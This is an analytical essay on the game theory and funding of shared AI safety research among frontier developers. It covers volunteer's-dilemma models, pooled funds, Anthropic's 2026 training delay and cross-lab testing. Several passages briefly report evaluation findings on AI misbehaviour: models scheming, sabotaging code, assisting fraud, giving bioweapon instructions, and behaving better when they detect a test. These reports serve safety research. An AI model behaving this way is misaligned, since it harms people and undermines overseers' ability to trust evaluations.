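A developer can achieve more by publishing a good safety method than by slowing down, because the method can make everybody's models safer, while slowing down affects only the developer's own models. In Gan's baseline, a method that cut the hazard at all three developers by a third would lower the risk from 75% to about 60%. This reduction is slightly larger than what one developer achieves by almost stopping its capability research while its rivals keep their speed.

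Some of the gain would be lost because safer developers race faster. Making safety research 25% more productive at every developer would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if they kept the same speed. But the developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Gan's model does not show how much developers would choose to spend on safety, because it fixes that amount. It has to, since its payoffs place no value on serving customers during the takeoff period, and a developer free to choose would move all its customers' compute into safety. The model therefore explains why developers go too fast, which is a different failure from not paying for research. Gan did try imposing a larger safety share on everyone. With 25% instead of 5%, racing developers put all of the remaining compute into capability research and the risk is 54%, compared with 4% if a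 common rule also limits their speed. (For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no speed limit, not to slow the race.)

Whether a developer loses its lead by investing in safety depends partly on where the resources come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a single regulated developer that can take compute for safety from its customers or from capability research. If it takes the compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on their original dates. In the baseline, cutting the service customers receive by 11.5%, mostly early in the period, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

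A developer loses less by taking compute for safety research from customers than from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period. Below that share, some should come from capability research as well. The better source also depends on how much compute customers get now. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, it would lose less by taking the compute from capability research.

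This model has only one developer, so badly served customers have no rival to switch to. In a competitive market, taking compute from customers might also make a developer lose its lead eventually, by lowering its revenue. That loss would still be slower and less certain than the loss from releasing a model late. A developer that can run a safety test on compute taken from customers therefore faces a situation closer to the original volunteer's dilemma than one that must take engineers off its next model.

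### When the lost lead costs more than the benefit

The cost c can include the value of the lost lead. Suppose three developers would each gain $100 million from the $20 million test. If building the test also delays the payer's next model, at a cost of $100 million, then c is $120 million and r is 1.2.

In this case, a developer that pays ends up $20 million worse off even if nobody else would have paid. Not paying is better whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so nobody pays in the only Nash equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, developers still sometimes pay by mistake. With B = 1, c = 1.2 and λ = 5, each developer pays with probability 11%, and at least one pays about 30% of the time.

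| Value of the lost lead | Cost ratio (r) | Nash: chance that each pays | QRE: chance that each pays | Nash: chance that somebody pays | QRE: chance that somebody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.2 | 55% | 53% | 91% | 89% |
| $60 million | 0.8 | 11% | 24% | 28% | 57% |
| $80 million | 1.0 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 43% |
| $100 million | 1.2 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 30% |
| $130 million | 1.5 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 14% |

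Under both theories, losing the lead does far more damage than the free riding in the original game. When the lead is worth nothing, somebody nearly always pays. Near r = 1, payment stops altogether under Nash play but declines smoothly under noisy play. The size of the difference depends on λ. At r = 1.2 under noisy play, somebody pays 49% of the time if λB is 2.5, as in the one-shot laboratory game, 16% if it is 9, as in the repeated game, and 3% if it is 20.

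The prospect of losing its lead makes a developer much less likely to pay but has little effect on the payment rate that is best for the group. In Gan's model someone always wins the prize, so what one developer loses by falling behind, its rivals gain. If the $100 million the payer loses goes to the other two, a single payment still leaves the three developers $280 million better off in total. If all three paid, they would be delayed equally and their relative positions would not change. The best common rate of payment therefore stays at 74%, the same as without the race, while the actual rate falls to 11% under QRE and to zero under Nash play.

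Part of the loss may be real, of course. Customers wait longer for a better model, and a foreign competitor may overtake everyone.

A payment at a cost ratio above 1 would be evidence against the simple Nash prediction, but not necessarily a mistake. The payer may get a private benefit that outsiders cannot see, such as easier recruitment or goodwill from regulators. When its rivals pay 11% of the time, a developer's payment is decisive 79% of the time. The payment is then worth $79 million and costs $120 million, so the developer gains by paying if its private benefit exceeds $41 million.

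If hidden benefits follow the logistic distribution that makes them indistinguishable from noise with λ = 5, about 11% of developers have hidden benefits large enough to make paying worthwhile. For these developers, the analyst's cost ratio of 1.2 is too high because it leaves out part of their benefit.

An anonymous fund might distinguish the two explanations. Developers that pay for the sake of their reputation would stop if nobody could tell who had paid, while those that misjudge the costs would keep paying. Without such a comparison, QRE is hard to refute here, because a regular QRE permits any payment rate below one half when r is above 1.

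Experimenters could also measure choices in a race directly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game, played by people and language models, in which a safe choice moves a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5. Over the expected nine rounds, a company that always plays safe falls 4.5 steps behind one that never does. However, unsafe choices in this game endanger only the company that makes them. To test the prediction about shared research, the game would need a safe choice that also protects the other companies.

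### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief would need to copy.

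Anthropic chose to delay its next model without an incident forcing it to. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

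This looks like a developer giving up time for the sake of safety, but how much the delay matters is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, although the forecasters thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

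The same group expects much more from limits on research itself. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) estimates that capping compute for capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI development by about a year.

In Gan's contest, a developer that finishes six weeks after two equal rivals has a 31% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Finishing three days late lowers its chance by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies figures for a hypothetical takeoff period to a present decision. The forecasters' estimate also concerns dangerous capabilities rather than sales, and Anthropic could still lose customers if its next product came out six weeks late.

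If the cost was small, then r may well have been below 1, and an ordinary Nash player could have made the same choice. Anthropic may also have expected a private benefit. It had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, in an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A newly listed company might profit from a reputation for caution, though investors could equally dislike a late product. No public evidence shows which of these considerations mattered most.

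Amodei's essay also called for government rules that would bind every developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a company in a race might want such rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company could want them for selfish reasons, public-spirited reasons or both.

The delay is an imperfect example of shared safety research because most of what it produces stays inside Anthropic. Better protection for one company's weights does not protect anyone else's. Better alignment of the next Claude model lowers a danger everyone shares, so rivals benefit without contributing, but they cannot use the result to align their own models. The people who moved to alignment work may produce methods that others could adopt, but those methods would become shared research only when Anthropic published them in enough detail for a competitor to use.

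## The AI Safety Fund and other research grants

A pooled fund lets developers share the cost of safety research without taking engineers off their next models. The AI Safety Fund is the main attempt so far. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body.

OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial commitment at over $10 million. The philanthropic donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation, which had not yet formally committed its money. The fund was to pay independent researchers, mainly to develop new ways to evaluate models and red-team them (deliberately try to make them misbehave). The companies also called the fund an important part of keeping their promise, made at the White House that year, to help outsiders find faults in their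 models. So each company may have benefited from being seen to pay, apart from any benefit from the research.

Only one donor's share seems to be public. Granted AI's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc* lists a $1 million grant from the McGovern Foundation in 2023 to the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that first ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. If the four companies had split the other $11 million equally, each would have paid $2.75 million. Their true average is probably lower, since the other philanthropists gave too.

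### What the fund paid for

Meridian invited the first grantees instead of holding an open competition, and it funded only research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule excluded tests of models before release, when a developer can still decide to withhold them. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. The fund held open calls for the second round and received more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Eleven recipients shared just over $5.2 million in November 2025. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme (pursue hidden aims).

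The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that check whether a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the test, and safety teams, regulators and academics can use it, so a developer can benefit without having paid into the fund. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, but at the end of 2025 the Forum still listed only its four founding companies as the fund's corporate supporters.

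A second product shows why some safety research is hard to share. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon. In June 2025, publication was waiting on a review of whether the material would itself be dangerous, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Such research may only reach a small circle of trusted users, which would make it a club good.

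Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The two rounds used about $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million remains before subtracting running costs. The Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. In September 2026, the Forum's news list had nothing about the fund after December 2025, and the companies have not announced new money for it.

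The fund is tiny compared with its donors' spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending about $45 billion on research and development in 2023, though most of that had nothing to do with frontier AI. At that rate, it spends $2.75 million in about half an hour. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work in November 2026 was probably also a larger commitment than the fund. If each of them costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), that is at least $50 million a year, about four times the total the fund has ever had.

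Any of the four companies could probably have paid for the whole fund alone, so they probably did not need to pool their money. Sharing the cost may have mattered more as a guarantee that no company would pay while its rivals did not.

### When one payment is not enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, one payment secures the whole benefit. A joint project may need several. Suppose that each of n players can pay c, that everyone gains B if at least k of them pay, and that nobody gets a refund if the project falls short. A player's payment then matters only if exactly k − 1 of the others pay. If the others each pay with probability p, a player is indifferent between paying and waiting when

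C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k) = r,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 payers from the other n − 1 players. With k = 1, this is the condition for the ordinary volunteer's dilemma.

If k is at least 2 and nobody else is paying, one player's money achieves nothing, so nobody paying is a Nash equilibrium, which is never the case in the volunteer's dilemma. When k is between 2 and n − 1, a player's chance of being decisive is small if the others rarely pay or nearly always pay. The equation can therefore have two solutions, or none if the cost ratio is too high.

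The table shows this for five developers with a cost ratio of 0.2. Each would gain $100 million from a joint project and would have to put in $20 million.

| Payers needed (k) | Highest common rate of payment in equilibrium | Chance that the project succeeds at that rate | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 87% | none |
| 2 | 55% | 87% | 6% |
| 3 | 76% | 91% | 24% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% | 45% |
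| 5 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The other solution, about 24%, is a tipping point. When a project needs three payers and the developers expect one another to pay slightly more often than that, paying is the better choice, and the rate climbs towards 76%. If they expect slightly less, waiting is better, and the rate falls to zero. A demanding project can therefore attract a high rate of payment, because each developer knows that the others need its contribution. But the developers must trust one another much more for the project to get started.

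Companies can build that trust by talking to each other. The four founders announced the AI Safety Fund jointly, so each presumably knew before committing that the others would take part. The model assumes that companies decide separately, without knowing each other's choices, so it probably describes this decision badly.

The fund also doesn't look much like a threshold project. It made 23 grants averaging $400,000. If one company had withheld $2.75 million, the fund could still have made all but about seven of them. Individual projects do have thresholds, since half a virology test is of little use, but the fund as a whole is closer to the case where each contribution adds to the benefit.

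When contributions add up, each developer gives only while another dollar returns at least a dollar to it. Suppose that when the fund holds G million dollars, another dollar is worth 10/G dollars to each of four developers. Each stops giving once the total reaches $10 million. But another dollar is worth 40/G dollars to the four together, so the group would do best with $40 million. No developer has to be decisive, and there is little danger that the fund gets nothing, but it may stay at a quarter of the best size.

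A small fund does not prove this happened, since $12 million would also be enough if the companies thought outside research was worth little to anyone. We cannot tell the two explanations apart without an estimate of what the grants achieved.

### How people behave when a group needs several payers

*Quantal Response Equilibria in a Generalized Volunteer’s Dilemma and Step-level Public Goods* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa, 2015) fits QRE to two older threshold experiments. Robyn Dawes and colleagues (1986) had groups of seven play once, and Amnon Rapoport and Dalit Eshed-Levy (1989) had groups of five play 25 rounds.

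| Group and payers needed | Cost ratio | Share who paid | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, three needed | 0.5 | 51% | 50% |
| Seven, five needed | 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| Seven, five needed (follow-up) | 0.5 | 26% | 26% |
| Five, three needed | 0.4 | 37% | 37% |

The cost ratio in all these games is too high for a mixed equilibrium in which everyone pays with the same probability. The only symmetric equilibrium is the one where nobody pays, and subjects plainly didn't play it. Kawagoe and colleagues correctly conclude that QRE does better, but it is easy to improve on a prediction that nobody pays.

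The two exact matches are weak evidence for QRE, because the researchers fitted a separate λ to each row. They did the same with the volunteer's dilemma data of Goeree and colleagues, where their estimates run from 0 in pairs to about 28 per dollar in groups of nine. QRE fails to fit the second row. With this cost ratio, paying lowers a player's expected earnings at every common rate of payment, so QRE can't predict a rate above 50%. If the true rate were 50%, a rate of 64% or more in 70 choices would occur in only about one experiment in a hundred. Since the follow-up used the same group size, threshold and payoffs, no single λ can explain both 64% and 26%.

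Each λ gives exactly one common rate of payment in the volunteer's dilemma, but in the five-player game the best-fitting λ also permits two other rates, about 6% and 43%. Even an analyst who knew λ exactly couldn't say which of the three to expect.

Kawagoe and colleagues also corrected Goeree and Holt's claim that the rate of payment in a threshold game always falls to zero as players become more precise. The rate does fall to zero when the cost is high, but when the cost is low enough, it can settle at the higher of the two mixed equilibria. With three payers needed and a cost of $20 million, the five developers' rate of payment would move towards 76%. At λ = 5 per $100 million, each developer pays 64% of the time, and the project succeeds 75% of the time.

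Suppose the cost doubles to $40 million per developer. At λ = 5, the developers pay 46% of the time and the project succeeds 43% of the time. At λ = 9, they pay 3% of the time and the project practically never succeeds. Laboratory estimates of λB include both 2.5 and 9, so QRE gives almost no prediction for an expensive joint project.

Bolle and Spiller's four-player experiment is more informative because it kept the cost ratio at 0.4 while changing the number of payers needed. When the group needed one, two, three or four payers, subjects paid about 36%, 53%, 62% and 78% of the time. If their choices were independent, this increase was too small to keep groups from failing more often as the threshold rose, with success rates of about 83%, 72%, 51% and 36%. Practice helped when all four had to pay, and subjects did so 90% of the time in the second half of the experiment.

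*Cooperation against all predictions* (Bolle and Spiller, 2021) reports even more cooperation when everybody is needed. It covers four rather different games of this kind, each with four players. Three standard theories for choosing between equilibria predicted that nobody would pay, but subjects paid between 70.3% and 99.7% of the time. If four players each pay independently 70.3% of the time, all four pay in only 24% of cases, compared with 99% at the upper end of the range.

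The players' sense of being decisive seems to explain part of this. In the first experiment, being decisive in one round multiplied a subject's odds of paying in the next by about 2.4. Bolle and Spiller infer that these subjects expected to be decisive again, although they did not ask the subjects. It was reasonable to expect some carry-over, although Bolle and Spiller regard the expectation as odd because the computer formed new groups every round. The computer drew the groups from the same eight people, and on average more than two-fifths of a subject's partners had also been partners in the previous round.

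Companies face the same few rivals every time, so they have more reason than these students did to learn from the last round. A developer that saw a joint project nearly fail might be quicker to pay for the next one, while one whose money wasn't needed might hold back.

Developers also don't know where the threshold is, because nobody knows how much research would make a model safe. More uncertainty about the threshold can drive contributions to zero if people don't value the project enough, according to the experimental study *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*.

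### Money from governments and philanthropists

Since 2025, the larger sums for independent safety research have come through programmes that developers do not run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Besides grants, it offered researchers computing power from AWS and Anthropic, as reported in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

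OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, when the total rose to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, about a fifth. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and 60 won grants. One project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies how rules and incentives could help keep advanced AI under control.

UK AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. About 740 applicants were turned away, so a lack of researchers who wanted the money was not the obstacle.

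In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, with support from Google's charitable arm. The research concerns dangers that arise when many AI agents belonging to different people interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making each model safe is not enough when agents interact this way. This is a natural subject for joint funding, because no developer controls the other agents that its own agents will meet. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier (University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*), so the budget might support anything from ten large projects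 to several dozen smaller ones.

In July 2026, Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, more than 13 times the size of the AI Safety Fund and more than four times that of the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the frontier developers. Coefficient Giving, its only funder for now, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the AI Safety Fund took about a year to get from its open calls to its second round of awards.

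Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 (Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026)). It looks like a volunteer with low costs and a high benefit, since its purpose is to pay for such work and it isn't in the AI race, so it can't fall behind by doing so.

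Future outside funding may also depend on the developers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which Anthropic has since done. If people who got rich from AI companies become the main donors, a fall in those companies' value would cut developers' own safety budgets and outside grants at the same time.

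### Whether outside money displaces developers' money

In the volunteer's dilemma, an outside funder is one more player who might pay. Suppose it will build the $20 million test with probability s, and that the developers know s but must decide before they learn what it has done. A developer is then indifferent when

(1 − s)(1 − p)^(n−1) = r.

As s rises, p must fall, which raises r(1 − p), the chance that neither the outsider nor any developer pays. Once s reaches 1 − r (80% in the example), the developers stop paying. The table gives the figures for five developers, with λ = 5 per $100 million in the QRE columns.

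| Chance that the outsider pays (s) | Nash: chance that each developer pays | Nash: chance that nobody pays | QRE: chance that each developer pays | QRE: chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 13.4% | 41% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 15.9% | 36% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 0% | 20.0% | 31% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

Under Nash play, an unreliable funder makes the test slightly less likely to exist, because the developers cut back by more than the funder adds. Under QRE the developers cut back much less, so the funder makes the test more likely to exist.

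A funder can avoid most of the harm by announcing its decision before the developers make theirs. If it declines half the time and says so, the developers play the original game in those cases, and under Nash play nobody pays in 6.7% of all cases instead of 15.9%. On this view, UK AISI helped other funders by saying early that it probably wouldn't run a second round in 2026.

Displacement is even simpler when contributions add up. In the earlier example, four developers stop giving once their fund holds $10 million. If a foundation puts in $3 million, the developers give $7 million and the total doesn't change. Outside money increases the total only if it exceeds what the developers would have given.

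In a threshold game, outside money can lead developers to pay. If a project needs three payers and a foundation covers one share, the tipping point drops from 24% to 6%. If the foundation covers two shares, only one developer needs to pay, so the game becomes an ordinary volunteer's dilemma and it is no longer an equilibrium for nobody to pay. Each developer then pays less often than in the best equilibrium of the original game, but the project no longer depends on all of them trusting one another.

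All these predictions assume that outside research can fully replace the developers' own, which it can't. Developers can test models that outsiders have not seen, and outsiders can criticise a model without having a product to sell. When OpenAI announced its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it said that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas developed outside the frontier laboratories. The more the two kinds of research differ, the less reason a grant for outside work gives developers to cut their own.

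No study seems to measure whether developers cut their safety spending when outsiders pay, and the public evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project after other donors had already put up £15 million, which is the opposite of what simple displacement predicts. All four founders of the AI Safety Fund went on to back either the Alignment Project or the multi-agent call. But they have not visibly refilled their own fund, while philanthropic money has grown several times over. They may have moved their giving from one programme to another without increasing it. Only OpenAI's share is public, so the totals are not enough to tell whether they did.

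Grants also don't show whether companies changed their internal budgets. An OpenAI vice president told DIGIT that the grant "complements our internal alignment work", but a company would be unlikely to say publicly that a grant had replaced its own work. A better test would compare research topics. It would be decent evidence of displacement if developers published fewer biological tests of their own after the virology test appeared, while their work on topics without outside grants continued as before.

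Outside funders may also take researchers away from developers. Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit salaries, and Coefficient Giving believes that many employees of frontier companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, which it now offers to fund. When a developer loses its best safety researchers, its next test costs more, and the developer becomes less likely to pay for it. Everyone else could lose little or even gain, though, because a researcher at a nonprofit is probably freer to publish than one whose employer wants to keep its methods from rivals.

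## Safety tests that one developer pays for and others can use

A developer that pays for a safety test on its own and then publishes it is more like Diekmann's volunteer than a donor to a pooled fund is. Two cases since 2025 come close to this. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their tests on the other's models, and Anthropic gave away an auditing tool called Petri.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

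In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and in August they published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, whether jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios about misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

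The Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions first, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more facts. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved best. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making biological weapons.

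The exercise probably took little work, since OpenAI reused its existing tests with few changes and found them mostly easy to run. It is also a poor example of volunteering, because each company had to test the other's models to get the main benefit, which was having its own models tested. Google could read the results without taking part, but they didn't cover Google's models.

The companies have not published a second round. Soon after the first, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access (the connection through which outside software uses a model) in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two came close to a new, legally binding agreement in 2026. Each company would have had access only to models the other already sold, and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according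 to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

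Much of this testing doesn't require an agreement between developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Anthropic and UK AISI researchers, describes models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. Anyone who can buy access to a model can run such experiments if the terms of use allow it. A rival's cooperation matters more when a test requires relaxed safeguards, as in 2025, or an unreleased model. The 2026 draft excluded unreleased models, so its collapse may have mattered less than the headlines suggested.

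### Petri and other released tools

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. The user describes a scenario in a short seed instruction. One AI model, the auditor, then acts out the scenario in a conversation with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

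Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Running each scenario with two auditors produces 362 transcripts per model, and three judges turn these into 1,086 scores. Anthropic doesn't say how much Petri cost to build, but it didn't bear the whole cost. The British government paid for Inspect, the UK AISI testing framework that Petri runs on, and two fellowship programmes, one of them Anthropic's own, supplied some of the labour.

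UK AISI uses Petri, and Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). It is less clear how much rival developers use it on their own models. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (not the Meridian Institute, which first ran the AI Safety Fund). Anthropic can therefore stop paying for maintenance without the tool disappearing, as long as someone funds Meridian Labs.

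Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists other releases besides Petri, including datasets for checking whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning (April 2025), a tool called Bloom that generates tests for a chosen behaviour (December 2025), and AuditBench (March 2026), a set of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours for researchers to practise auditing.

Other companies have given tools away. Meta released CyberSecEval, which tests whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks, in December 2023, and Microsoft released PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit, in early 2024. OpenAI regularly publishes its models' scores on some of its tests. Scores are useful to customers and regulators, but a rival can't use them to examine its own model. OpenAI in turn draws on published work by outside researchers for its test of whether a model will reveal a password.

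### What the record can show

Petri fits the prediction that one developer pays and others benefit, except that the British government also helped. But OpenAI and Anthropic probably each paid for some tests that the other already had. Before the 2025 swap, both had built tests for scheming and for cooperation with misuse, and OpenAI found that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research priorities.

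Anthropic has paid repeatedly, as the cheapest-pays equilibrium would predict if its cost ratio were the lowest. But its blog covers only its own work. A fair comparison would need equally complete lists for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the companies' costs, which they don't publish.

Counting released tools makes developers look better at supplying shared research than they are, because the count leaves out tests that nobody built. Outsiders know about the abandoned agreement of 2026, a rare visible failure, only because people close to the talks spoke to a reporter.

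In theory, the number of duplicates can help to correct this bias. Suppose there are a hundred possible tests, and five developers with a cost ratio of 0.2 play the mixed Nash equilibrium for each. About 13 of the tests will have no builder, 33 will have one, and 54 will have two or more. An outsider sees only the 87 that exist, 38% of which have a single builder. With a cost ratio of 0.4, about 32 tests are missing, and 60% of the visible ones have a single builder. So the rarer duplicates are among the visible tests, the more tests are likely to be missing.

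The same reasoning works for QRE, because developers there also pay independently at a common rate. The reasoning fails if the developers have settled on a regular payer. Every visible test then has a single builder, so the method would imply that almost all tests are missing when none are. An outsider who can't see in-house tests will also undercount the duplicates.

A better approach is to list the kinds of research that would be useful and then look for gaps. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven categories. Two categories were empty because no paper was specifically about making interactions between AI systems safe or about controlling models that might be working against their developers. These gaps are the closest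 thing to a record of research the companies didn't pay for, although they may have done such work without publishing it.

### When paying is worthwhile anyway

The dilemma may not exist, because a developer that publishes a good test may sell more products, recruit better researchers or influence the standards that regulators adopt. If this private return is worth v, the net cost of paying is c − v. In the five-developer example, a return of $10 million halves the cost ratio to 0.1 and lowers the chance that nobody builds the test in the Nash equilibrium from 13.4% to 5.6%. If the return is more than $20 million, each developer does better by paying, regardless of what the others do.

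In that case, five developers would build five similar tests. But some private returns may go only to the first developer to publish, since a company gets little credit for the fourth auditing tool. If being first is worth more than $20 million, each developer would rather pay than have a rival do it, so they would hurry to publish instead of waiting. In both situations, a valuable test would be built soon.

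Delaney and colleagues considered three such returns: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. The papers' topics fit their analysis fairly well. The largest category, with 39% of the papers, was better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Only 4% were about models' tendency to seek power, where a remedy might make a product less capable. Free riding alone would not explain this difference, since rivals can use a published training method as easily as a published test.

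Companies also appear to want to look safe. In September 2026, Axios (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting for the "safety crown" while they prepared to sell shares to the public. Petri may have helped Anthropic's reputation for safety. In the results published with version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about equally well and better than the other models. The judges came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which limits favouritism. However, recent Claude models' outputs mentioned being tested much more often than those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

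The influence on standards is real but has a drawback. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to develop evaluations themselves so that they can shape them, perhaps to look rigorous but be easy to pass. Such a test could have a high v for its builder and a low B for everyone else. In October 2026, evaluators raised a similar concern, warning that their independence was at risk as OpenAI and Anthropic discussed control over safety reports (Antonelli 2026, *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA*).

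Later events fit the analysis less well. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Only one of the 80 papers was in that category. Anthropic has since published several more studies of this kind, and AuditBench consists of 56 such models. Perhaps Anthropic's reputation among researchers is worth more than Delaney and colleagues assumed, or perhaps its staff care about the work. They deliberately left companies' values out of the analysis. Either way, a rival with different staff might not fund such work.

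Private returns also better explain why a developer would build a test than why it would give the test away. A developer can use an unpublished test to make its products more useful or to satisfy a regulator. It needs to publish the test only to gain reputation or influence over standards.

### When withholding is worthwhile

Publishing also has drawbacks, which can outweigh those two benefits. Besides the risk of improving competitors' products, Delaney and colleagues mention that papers on robustness can show attackers how to get past a defence, and that some research stays private only because nobody wants to write it up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, some of which is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic's alternative is to give a team from METR, a nonprofit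 evaluator, access like an employee's and let METR publish its conclusions. This tells outsiders more about the risks at Anthropic without giving rivals a method they can run.

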